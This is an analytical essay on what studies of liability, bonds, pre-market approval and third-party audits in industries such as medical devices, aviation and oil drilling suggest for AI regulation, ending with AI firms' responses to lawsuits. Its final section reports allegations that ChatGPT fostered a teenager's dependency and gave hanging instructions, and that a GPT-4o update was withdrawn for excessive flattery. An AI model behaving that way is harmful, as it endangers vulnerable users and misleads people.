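Galasso and Luo measured the effect on companies that made implants. They left out jaw and breast implants, where the failures had occurred, and compared patents for other implants, such as heart valves, with patents for non-implanted devices. Before 1990, implant categories averaged about 0.52 fewer patents a year than the other categories. After 1990, the other categories averaged 2.06 patents a year, so implant categories would have averaged 1.54 had the earlier difference held. They fell 0.56 short of that, a drop of 36%. This shortfall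 grew until the data ended in 1995, as more suppliers withdrew. Both minor and heavily cited patents declined, and applications to the FDA to sell high-risk implants fell by about half relative to other devices.

The loss of suppliers probably explains much of the decline in implant patenting. Patients' fear of implants or implant makers' fear of being sued could also have caused it, so Galasso and Luo compared American implant makers with foreign ones, which sold to the same American patients under the same liability law but could more easily buy materials abroad. Patenting by American companies fell significantly more. Hospital records also showed no drop in implant operations relative to other operations. It is harder to say whether society was worse off. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices were worth $4.1 billion a year or more, but that figure does not fully count the injuries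 that some of them would have caused.

In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protected suppliers from liability for an implant if they took no part in designing, testing or making it and their material was not itself defective. The act also let them ask a court to dismiss a case early. Within four or five years, implant patenting by American companies returned to its old level relative to other devices. The act may not be the only cause, because implant makers had also been finding new materials and offering suppliers better protection by contract.

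DuPont changed which customers it would sell to. A frontier developer is in a similar position when it sells one model to thousands of businesses, a few of which use it for something risky. Galasso and Luo suggest that suppliers could withdraw in the same way in AI and robotics, because small companies that would go bankrupt in a big lawsuit depend on a few rich suppliers. In Tsoy's model, the companies would have adjusted their prices and carried on, but DuPont apparently did not think it worth negotiating new terms with many small buyers who brought in almost no revenue. An AI developer might feel the same about a start-up that makes a tool for diagnosing rare diseases, and prohibit medical uses.

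DuPont's record in court also weakens Ramakrishnan's argument that negligence liability would let careful developers keep offering useful but risky help. DuPont never lost a trial but withdrew anyway because winning its cases cost far more than the business was worth.

The comparison has limits. DuPont could truthfully say that it knew little about jaw joints, but an AI developer trains the model that gives the bad advice and often runs it on its own computers. Developers may also earn much of their revenue from risky uses, such as writing software, so withdrawing from those uses would be expensive. A faulty chatbot could plausibly lead to as many claimants as the roughly 1,600 patients and spouses who sued DuPont, but a pandemic or a large cyberattack would probably lead to far more. A company that loses access to an implant material may need years to test a substitute, whereas a start-up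 can sometimes switch to another developer's model in days, if any other developer will serve it.

### Manufacturers in the middle of a lawsuit

In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) went on to study manufacturers that were defendants themselves. They followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020, recording when each applied to the FDA to sell a new product and when it was a defendant in a mass lawsuit over that type of product. These lawsuits lasted about seven years on average.

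During a lawsuit, defendants were about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device in the category concerned. Competitors in that category who had not been sued also cut back, but by less. The effect did not spread to neighbouring types of device. Companies kept patenting at the same rate, and new products returned soon after the lawsuit ended. Devices released during and after litigation were less often linked to deaths and injuries than those released before.

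A company may hold back new products during a lawsuit because the case takes up money and managers' time, and because a redesigned product can help the plaintiffs argue that the old design was defective. For the second reason, liability may delay repairs that it was expected to speed up.

A failing type of device may attract lawsuits and lose new products for the same underlying reason, so Galasso and Luo looked for events that changed the number of lawsuits without changing the devices. First, between 1999 and 2019, the FDA collected injury reports on 100 types of device in a database that it never opened to the public, and the secrecy affected how likely litigation was. Second, the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* barred many state-law suits over devices that had passed the FDA's most demanding review, and lawsuits over those devices then became less common. The evidence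 from both events confirmed the original finding that litigation reduces the introduction of new products.

Large device makers resemble frontier AI developers more than most firms in this literature do. They are wealthy, they sell technically complicated products, and the people their products harm usually know which product they used. A family suing over a chatbot also knows this, though a company that criminals attacked with an AI system's help seldom knows which system they used. But a seven-year pause in one product line would be much more expensive for an AI developer than for a device maker, because the AI developer would miss many generations of models. The developer might decide to keep releasing and accept a weaker position in court.

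Reports that only a regulator can read, like those in the secret database, may do little to help injured people sue. The confidential summaries of internal risk that SB 53 requires are therefore unlikely to strengthen the threat of lawsuits.

### When users lose the right to sue

Sales of light aircraft in the United States fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, while lawsuits against the makers grew. Planes last for decades, and a company could be sued over one it had built in the 1940s. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended manufacturers' liability for planes with fewer than 20 seats once they were 18 years old.

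Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this cut-off to study pilots and owners. Manufacturers make their main safety decisions when they design a model, so turning 18 does not change how well a plane is built. If accidents change at that age, the people flying and maintaining the plane have probably changed their behaviour. The study combined government registration and accident records for 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003 and compared planes over 18 with younger ones, before and after the law, adjusting for model, age, year of manufacture and type of owner.

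Helland and Tabarrok found that accidents fell by about 11% among planes whose owners could no longer sue the manufacturer. Planes that turned 18 in the years after the law showed almost the same drop. The published version of their paper raised the estimate to 13.6%, according to a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013). In 1993 the planes in the data had 1,778 accidents that killed 689 people. Helland and Tabarrok estimated that the law prevented about 150 accidents and 58 deaths a year.

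Owners retired old planes sooner and flew them much less at night, when accidents are more likely to be fatal. Pilots of exempt planes were also more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The evidence that they flew fewer hours in total was weak, because the figures were rough.

The estimated drop due to the law depends partly on how the researchers account for a plane's age. It was 19% when they assumed that risk rises in a straight line with age, and 11% when they allowed for a curved relationship. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987 and found no effect, as expected if the real law caused the drop. A direct comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes showed a drop of about 15%, but it could have been due to chance.

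Manufacturers also responded by returning to the market. Cessna and Beech, which had stopped making small aircraft, started again soon after 1994, and Piper came back after a bankruptcy. The economy was growing too, so the law may not have been the only cause. The study cannot show whether lighter liability made new planes less safe, because it deliberately holds design constant. Manufacturers could still be sued over each new plane for 18 years, so they still had much of their reason to be careful.

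The result carries over to AI users who can protect themselves. The man on warfarin might be more likely to ask a pharmacist before following a chatbot's advice if he could not sue. But a pilot risks his own life and knows a good deal about flying, while many chatbot users cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. The result does not apply to people harmed by someone else's use of AI, such as a company hacked by another person's agent, because they cannot lower their risk by using the AI less. The aircraft makers were also poorer than today's frontier developers and sold designs that changed little for years. The closest thing in AI to an old Cessna is an open-weight model, which people can keep using long after its developer has moved on to newer ones.

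### Firms that could not pay

Operators must plug exhausted oil and gas wells to keep them from polluting groundwater or leaking methane. In Texas, many small operators instead went out of business and left their "orphan" wells to the state. To reduce this judgment-proof problem among thousands of small companies, Texas passed a law in June 2001 that required every operator to post a bond. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) explains that insurers set bond prices according to an operator's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs.

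*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses the fact that the bond requirement reached operators at different times. Texas assigns each operator a month in which to renew its licence, and the requirement applied from the operator's first renewal after the start of March 2002. For a year, some operators had bonds and others did not, and they could not choose which group they were in. The table, from Boomhower's online appendix, gives the share of operators that left the industry. Each year runs from March to February.

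| Operators by size | 2001–02 | 2002–03, when the rule took effect | 2003–04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The rule hardly affected large operators, but it pushed out the small ones with the worst environmental records, and most of their production moved to bigger companies with better records. The small operators that remained produced about 5% less. Operators leaving the industry orphaned about 16 wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter.

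Well blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas, fell by 69%, but this figure is less certain because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to operators and had to use statewide totals. The drop was 51% when he used Louisiana, which had not changed its rules, as a comparison. That is only a rough check, because Louisiana has fewer operators and a different mix of operator sizes. He also reviewed the other rules Texas adopted in 2001 and 2002 and found mostly procedural changes, which are unlikely to explain the results.

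Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reported that the bonds covered about $2,500 a well, when plugging one cost $20,000 to $40,000. After oil prices slumped, another wave of bankruptcies left the state with more abandoned wells. Companies can also get rid of a liability by selling the asset. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, a 2026 study of the American industry by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, found that low-revenue wells often pass to low-revenue companies, which are less likely to plug them.

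After Texas introduced its bond rule, well operators took more care and some left the business, and the exits accounted for much of the improvement. A bond rule for AI would probably have the same effect on small companies that adapt models or run agents. Four in five of the Texas operators earned less than about $1.05 million a year, and frontier developers resemble them only in that each could cause more harm than its assets would cover. Insurers in Texas also had thousands of similar businesses and long accident records to draw on. Wells stay in place for decades and their dangers are familiar, whereas nobody has years of data on a model released last month.

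Large companies can create the same problem deliberately by putting dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets. In 1998, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court made it harder to make a parent company pay to clean up its insolvent subsidiary's toxic waste. Some regional appeals courts had been making parents pay if they had the power to control the subsidiary, while others already used a narrower test, so the ruling changed the law in only part of the country. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) compared plants in the two sets of regions, using data on 6,953 parent companies. They made comparisons among plants with the same parent and among plants that use the same chemicals.

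In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parent companies had gained protection put 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than comparison plants. They also made 15% to 17% fewer process changes to reduce pollution. Their output and employment did not change noticeably, so the extra waste came from taking less care rather than producing more. The effect was concentrated in financially weak subsidiaries and in companies whose executives stood to gain more from risk. Companies could have moved their dirtiest processes to plants where the ruling protected them, which would exaggerate the effect, but the steady output makes a large shift unlikely. The figures also depend on plants' own pollution reports.

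The parent companies that Akey and Appel studied may be the most instructive firms in these studies for AI, because they had money but took less care when the law protected it from claims. A wealthy developer could likewise run a risky product through a thinly funded subsidiary, or license a dangerous model to a small partner. Chemical companies already seem to use subsidiaries this way. Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes research on the 67 largest American chemical groups. A leaking landfill harms its neighbours, possibly years later, so it resembles diffuse harm from AI more than a sudden disaster. But chemical plants change their equipment slowly, and an effect that takes five years to measure would span several generations of AI models.

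### Approval before sale

Researchers have mostly studied what happens when a government makes approval faster or easier. American drug companies must prove to the FDA that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. In the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, Congress let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the agency promised to meet deadlines. Reviews became much quicker.

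*Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life by giving patients earlier access to drugs. Its deliberately pessimistic estimate of the harm, based on drugs that the FDA approved in this period and that later left the market for safety reasons, was about 56,000 years of life lost. The main uncertainty is how fast reviews would have become without the law. The FDA applied the new system to the whole country, so no region kept the old one for comparison.

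Another study suggests that the deadlines the agency used to speed up its reviews affected drug safety. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline had several times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons or given a new severe warning. FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal, and so few drugs are withdrawn that a handful of cases can change the result a lot. Still, an official with a fixed number of weeks to examine a frontier model would face similar pressure to approve it at the last minute.

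The FDA sorts medical devices by risk and reviews the riskiest most strictly. Galasso and Luo, reviewing earlier research, cite Stern (2017), which found that the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk device to the FDA waited about seven months longer for approval than the companies that followed. The extra wait had little to do with how novel the technology was, and it shrank once the agency published clear guidelines for testing that kind of device. Frontier developers are nearly always bringing something new, and evaluators do not agree on the tests, so early reviews of AI models would probably face similar delays.

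Rogers (2023) compared types of device that the FDA had moved into a category with lighter review with similar types that it had not moved. After the change, companies developed more new technology, especially small companies, while serious injuries and deaths did not measurably rise and fell in some groups. Rogers thinks this may be because devices with lighter review have less protection from lawsuits, which gives their makers more reason to be careful. The drop in lawsuits after the *Riegel* decision fits this explanation. The main doubt is that officials presumably deregulate devices they already think are safe, so the finding gives little support for lighter review of products whose dangers nobody understands.

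Grennan and Town (2020) studied coronary stents, small tubes that hold arteries open. Europe let companies sell them after less testing than the United States required, so European patients got new ones earlier. But strict testing also encouraged the use of good products, because doctors who doubt a device's quality are slower to adopt it. Demanding tests might similarly reassure a hospital or bank that is hesitant to use an AI system.

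Approval affects when companies release products and which ones they develop. Drug and device companies are similarly wealthy to frontier developers, but their products are much easier to review. A drug stays chemically the same after approval, and companies can estimate its dangers from trials on thousands of people. AI developers change their models every few months or more often, so a reviewer would have to decide which changes need a new approval. Most people hurt by a bad drug are patients who hoped to benefit from it, but a model could help someone attack strangers, and a trial on willing users would reveal little about that risk.

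### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator that lacks experts can let the companies it regulates do part of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify every new airliner before it carries passengers in the United States, has long authorised manufacturers' employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017, shows that this delegation can fail, though one case cannot show how often it does.

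Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from its European rival Airbus, which had begun selling a more fuel-efficient plane. Airlines wanted a plane their 737 pilots could fly without expensive new training, and Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if the FAA required simulator sessions. The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing made it much more powerful during development. Some of the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know were not told about that change, and the pilot manuals left MCAS out.

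On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered flight-control software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It told pilots how to respond but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed for a similar reason, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

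Investigators for the House transportation committee blamed both Boeing and the FAA in 2020. They cited a 2016 company survey of Boeing employees who did work on the FAA's behalf, in which 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure. These employees were checking their own employer's work, a conflict of interest that a randomised trial of pollution auditors has examined. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in choosing such employees and required manufacturers to disclose more about systems that can take control of a plane.

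Liability had not prevented the crashes either. Boeing had the money to pay damages, it was clearly the manufacturer of the planes, and the victims' families had every reason to sue. In January 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. The families' lawsuits and the grounding cost it more. A company that can expect such costs may still misjudge the risk if the people who know about a danger do not tell the people making the decisions, or if a rival is about to take its customers.

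The decisions at issue were how much care to take in the design and how much to tell the regulator. AI developers face similar decisions, because their own staff run most safety tests and know far more about their models than officials do. Delegation may not always be worse than having the regulator do all the checks itself. American airlines had a very good safety record while the FAA was delegating much of its work, and an agency that tried to check everything might have taken longer and still missed the same flaw. The FAA also had advantages that an AI regulator would lack. It had decades of engineering standards to apply and years to examine each design. When the plane proved dangerous, the FAA could ground every one, whereas nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers.

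## Experiments on liability, audits and managers

Randomised experiments avoid the main weakness of the studies of other industries because they choose at random who faces the rule. The experiments closest to the AI case involve polluting factories, students playing for small sums of money, and managers at companies that use AI.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An outside auditor that a company chooses and pays has a conflict of interest much like that of Boeing's in-house certifiers. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat to test what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors.

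Since 1996, a court order had required certain heavily polluting plants in the state to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and reported to the plant and the regulator. An auditor could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

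The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile factories, during the audit years 2009 and 2010. A random draw left 240 plants under the old system and moved 233 to a new one, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
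- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. The auditors there had not expected this. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

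| Share of readings | Old system, auditors | Old system, repeat visit | New system, auditors | New system, repeat visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne particles, just under the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| All pollutants, within the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat visits found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, although auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

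Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the trial. About three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, but adjusting for this made little difference. The old-system plants that the colleges revisited were not a fully random sample, because the researchers gave priority to those whose auditors also worked under the new system.

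Plants in the new system also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary). Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be chance. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the highest readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the plants had a history of violations.

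The share of readings within the limit barely rose, from 57% to 60%, because most of the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power over 70% of the time when inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was less than 50% over. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 a plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

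### Evaluators that AI developers pay

An AI developer that hires its own evaluator can decline to hire it again, which gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient, for example by ending tests early or calling a worrying result inconclusive. Gujarat's experience suggests that formal safeguards do little to prevent this while the client controls the work. California's rules for registered AI auditors, which restrict job negotiations and financial ties, look more like Gujarat's old safeguards than its reform. Under Ball's certification plan, developers would choose their certifier, much as the plants chose their auditors.

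Changing who pays auditors might not be enough. The trial made its changes as a package, so it cannot show what each would do alone, but Duflo and colleagues explain why a single change might fail. Without checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee without doing better work, or pass some of it back to the client. With checks alone, plants could still look for auditors known to be lenient. Random assignment would not help if the fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements. The pollution that auditors reported jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus. But the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have caused the jump.

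The reform would be harder to apply to AI. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, so a second visit gives a comparable figure. A test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon depends much more on the tester's skill and effort, so two honest teams could reach different answers. A regulator could pay a second team to rerun some tests on the same version of the model, but tying evaluators' pay to the results would be risky until the tests were reliable.

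Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, whereas few outsiders have the expertise to test frontier models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as they probably would in AI. Because a developer controls access to its unreleased models, an evaluator paid from a central fund would still need the developer's cooperation unless the law required access.

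The amount of misreporting in Gujarat is a poor guide to how much to expect from AI evaluators. Auditors there often charged less than an honest audit would have cost, and an evaluator with a scientific reputation to protect may report more honestly. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in markets with few auditors, but they add that recent American history suggests even very concentrated markets do not keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight.

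Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour in Gujarat because the regulator punished the worst polluters, including by cutting off their power. California's SB 53 sets no safety limit that an audit could show a developer had exceeded. It only requires developers to follow their own frameworks. An unfavourable audit could still hurt a developer in court, since SB 813 makes qualifying audits relevant evidence in injury suits. The threat of a lawsuit could then deter developers as power cuts deterred the plants. It would also give developers more reason to look for a lenient auditor, so the choice of auditor would matter more.

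### Laboratory games about accidents

Researchers cannot randomly assign companies to negligence or strict liability, but they can do this with students playing for money. Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (*Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, 2013) ran such a game at a laboratory in Jena, Germany, with 180 players, 60 under each of three rules.

Each player earned 40 units of money, worth about €6.70, by doing arithmetic. In each of up to ten rounds, there was a 5% chance of an accident that would wipe out another student's money. The player could pay one unit, about 17 cents, to cut that chance to 1%. Everyone decided before learning whether they would be the person who caused the harm or the victim.

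The victim stood to lose 30 units in some sessions and 50 in others. A player who caused an accident could afford to pay 30 but not 50. Paying for safety cost one unit. Under strict liability, it lowered the chance of paying at least 30 units by four percentage points, which saved the player at least 1.2 units on average. Under negligence, it removed a 5% chance of paying at least 30 units, which saved at least 1.5. With no liability, a player interested only in money would never pay for safety. The table shows how often players did.

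| Rule | Victim loses 30 | Victim loses 50 | Average | Prediction if players care only about money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 47% | 53% | 50% | 0% |
| Strict liability | 68% | 64% | 66% | 100% |
| Negligence | 69% | 72% | 70% | 100% |

Both liability rules made players more careful, and the difference between the two rules could easily be due to chance. But liability had a much smaller effect than the theory predicted, mainly because half the choices were already safe without it. Players who rated themselves as more selfish bought less safety when there was no liability, but not under either liability rule. If companies were like these players, liability would mostly change the behaviour of the less conscientious ones. However, the players were students who could protect someone in the same room for 17 cents, while a developer may have to delay a product worth hundreds of millions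 of dollars to protect strangers.

The game shows little about the judgment-proof problem, although players in half the sessions could not pay for the full loss. Players always had at least 35 units left, and safety is worth buying for anyone with more than 25 units under strict liability or more than 20 under negligence. The theory therefore correctly predicted that the larger loss would make no difference. A proper test would need poorer players. The theory predicts that those with 20 to 25 units would buy safety under negligence but not under strict liability, and that those with less than 20 would not buy it under either.

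An earlier experiment, Kornhauser and Schotter's *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (1990), found a difference between the rules. Players chose how much care to take over 35 rounds. Angelova and colleagues report that players under negligence settled on the required level of care, provided it was at or not far above the ideal, while players under strict liability took too much care in the early rounds and too little in the later ones. The negligence standard may have helped by giving players a target, whereas players under strict liability had to work out the best level themselves. The later game offered only a choice between paying for safety and not paying, which may be why the difference did not reappear. The two games also differed in other ways. For example, accidents in Kornhauser and Schotter's game cost the player money but hurt nobody else.

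This finding slightly favours a negligence rule for firms that are unsure how much safety is enough. But players in these games knew the required standard exactly, whereas courts have not yet settled what reasonable care means for a frontier model. Players in the Jena game also knew the odds of an accident, which AI developers do not.

Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019), in *Laws and Norms*, tested whether liability rules also influence people by setting a norm about what they owe to others. Players chose between actions that earned them money but could cost strangers money. Some played with no liability, some under strict liability and some under a negligence rule that made them pay only when the harm to others outweighed their own gain. The experiment also varied enforcement, so that in some games the expected payment was too small to deter a selfish player. Liability rules made people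 more willing to avoid harming others, and strict liability seemed to do so more than negligence. It is hard to know whether a company would respond this way, since the people who approve a release also answer to investors.

None of these games compared liability with safety rules set in advance. Angelova and colleagues listed that comparison as a task for future experiments.

### Managers told about AI regulation

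*How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) reports an August 2019 survey of 1,245 American managers about their plans for AI. The managers worked in healthcare, transport or retail, at businesses that used or might use AI and had at least 50 employees. The survey was not designed to study companies that develop AI models.

Each manager read a short text about AI in business, and chance decided how it ended. The control group read about general challenges such as bias and safety. The others read about one of four kinds of law:

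- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would have made companies disclose how their AI systems work and what effects they have
- the approach of the federal agency that regulates their industry
- existing law that already applied to AI, including tort, employment and civil rights law
- California's consumer privacy law

The managers then gave the number of business processes in which they would adopt AI over the following year, from zero to ten or more, and the average answer was 3.4. Reading about the Algorithmic Accountability Act lowered the number by 0.55, or about 16%. Reading about the industry's own regulator had no clear effect, and reading about the privacy law had a significant effect only after the researchers adjusted for many characteristics of the managers and their firms.

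The reminder about existing law is the most relevant to liability. Although it described no new law, it reduced planned adoption by at least as much as the Algorithmic Accountability Act did. Lee and colleagues infer that managers did not usually have existing law in mind and were unsure how it applied to AI. A developer's managers might likewise give little thought to lawsuits until something, such as a suit against a competitor, reminds them. But the reminder also mentioned employment and civil rights claims, so the effect may not have come from the risk of injury suits.

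Managers who read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act also said they would put an extra three percentage points of their AI budget into developing a strategy, taking most of it from employee training and AI software purchases. All four texts made managers rate safety as more important. Planned adoption fell more at firms with less than $10 million in revenue. Managers at large firms responded to the reminder of existing law by planning to hire more managers and spend more on strategy.

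The journal version of the study is Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022), *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*. Their summary for Brookings, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, adds that regulation could slow innovation at firms that use AI while encouraging it at firms that make AI. Galasso and Luo's study of medical devices gives some support to that idea, since doctors' fear of lawsuits seemed to encourage manufacturers to invent more.

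The Brookings summary also stresses that the study measured managers' intentions. They spent about seven minutes on an online form, and nobody checked whether their firms later adopted less AI. They may have been reacting to a law they had just read about, and the effect could fade within days. The survey predates the chatbots and agents that businesses now use, and a manager who turned down AI in 2019 gave up much less than one who does so today.

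### What AI companies' own staff expect

Little of the research on people who build AI products is experimental. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry staff published up to August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews and 28 used surveys, but only two ran controlled experiments. Staff had become more aware of the risks of AI, but many still lacked training and support from their employers. Deng and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft, suggest that the expectation of regulation can push companies to build up their capacity for responsible AI work. Pre-release rules would then have a benefit before they take effect, though its size cannot be measured from interviews.

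A limited search found no surveys or experiments from 2025 or 2026 that asked AI companies' staff how liability affects decisions to release models, though some may exist. The closest was *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), a survey of people who publish or use models on Hugging Face. It asks publishers what makes release difficult, but focuses on trust, documentation, the origins of models and governance. Anyone can publish a model on the site, so the survey's respondents may have little in common with the staff who decide on a frontier release.

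Researchers could check what staff say against what their companies do. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), researchers gave some German tax advisers information about automation, asked about their plans to use AI and recorded whether they clicked on a link to learn more. With the advisers' consent, they also matched the answers to job advertisements their firms posted from April to August 2025. Researchers could similarly ask safety staff at frontier developers how a new liability law would change the testing of the next model, then compare the answers with how long the company tests that model and when it releases it.

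## What AI companies did after being sued

AI companies have now spent two years answering lawsuits, with more at stake than the students in Jena, who risked a few euros, or the surveyed managers, who risked nothing. In early November 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) listed 13 product liability suits, eight against OpenAI and five against Character.AI and Google, along with six defamation suits. A year later, OpenAI alone faced dozens of private suits and suits by nine states and the province of British Columbia, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

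No jury appears to have decided an injury claim against a chatbot company. The jury that sided with OpenAI in May 2026 was hearing Elon Musk's suit over its move from nonprofit to profit-making company. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that the jurors found he had sued too late. So far, any effect of the injury suits has come from the cost of defending them, the publicity and the prospect of having to pay. Press coverage and new bills often arrived within weeks of the suits, so the order of events matters.

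### Character.AI and the Garcia case

Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer killed himself in February 2024, aged 14, after months of intense conversations on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. She sued the company, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida on 22 October 2024, alleging defective design and failure to warn. That same day, Character.AI announced safety measures including a notice after an hour of chatting, changes to make suggestive content less likely for minors, and a pop-up directing users who mention suicide to a helpline. These features would have taken more than a day to build, so the company must have started work on them before the suit, possibly because it expected legal trouble. In December, two more families sued in Texas. Within days, Character.AI announced a separate model for under-18s and promised parental controls, the first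 of which arrived in March 2025.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, she treated the mass-marketed app as a product and let claims proceed against Google as an upstream technology provider. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. Garcia still had to prove her claims, but the companies had lost their chance to end the case before paying for further litigation.

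The biggest change came on 29 October 2025, when Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. The announcement came five months after the ruling and 16 days after California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that lets injured users sue. It also came one day after two US senators proposed banning AI companions for minors. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, but a company defending itself in court has good reason not to attribute the change to the lawsuits.

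Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms they did not publish. Tech Justice Law, which helped represent Garcia, still listed the case as active in mid-February. The settlement meant that no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, so other judges are free to disagree with it.

### OpenAI and the coordinated cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. They allege that ChatGPT fostered emotional dependency and gave him instructions on hanging. They rely partly on strict products liability, arguing that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). OpenAI denies responsibility and blames Adam's "misuse" of the product (Hindustan Times,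 *From murders to suicides*).

A week after the suit, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month, and launched them on 29 September. A parent can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. This is the best example of a product change that a lawsuit may have caused, because it came quickly and closely matched the Raines' complaint. However, California's legislature was already working on SB 243 and the case had drawn worldwide press coverage, which may also have prompted the change.

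OpenAI introduced some safeguards before the Raines sued it. In April 2025, it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, after users complained. It added break reminders to ChatGPT on 4 August 2025, three weeks before the Raines' lawsuit. When eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, it pointed to those reminders, along with its parental controls and age-appropriate protections, as Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported.

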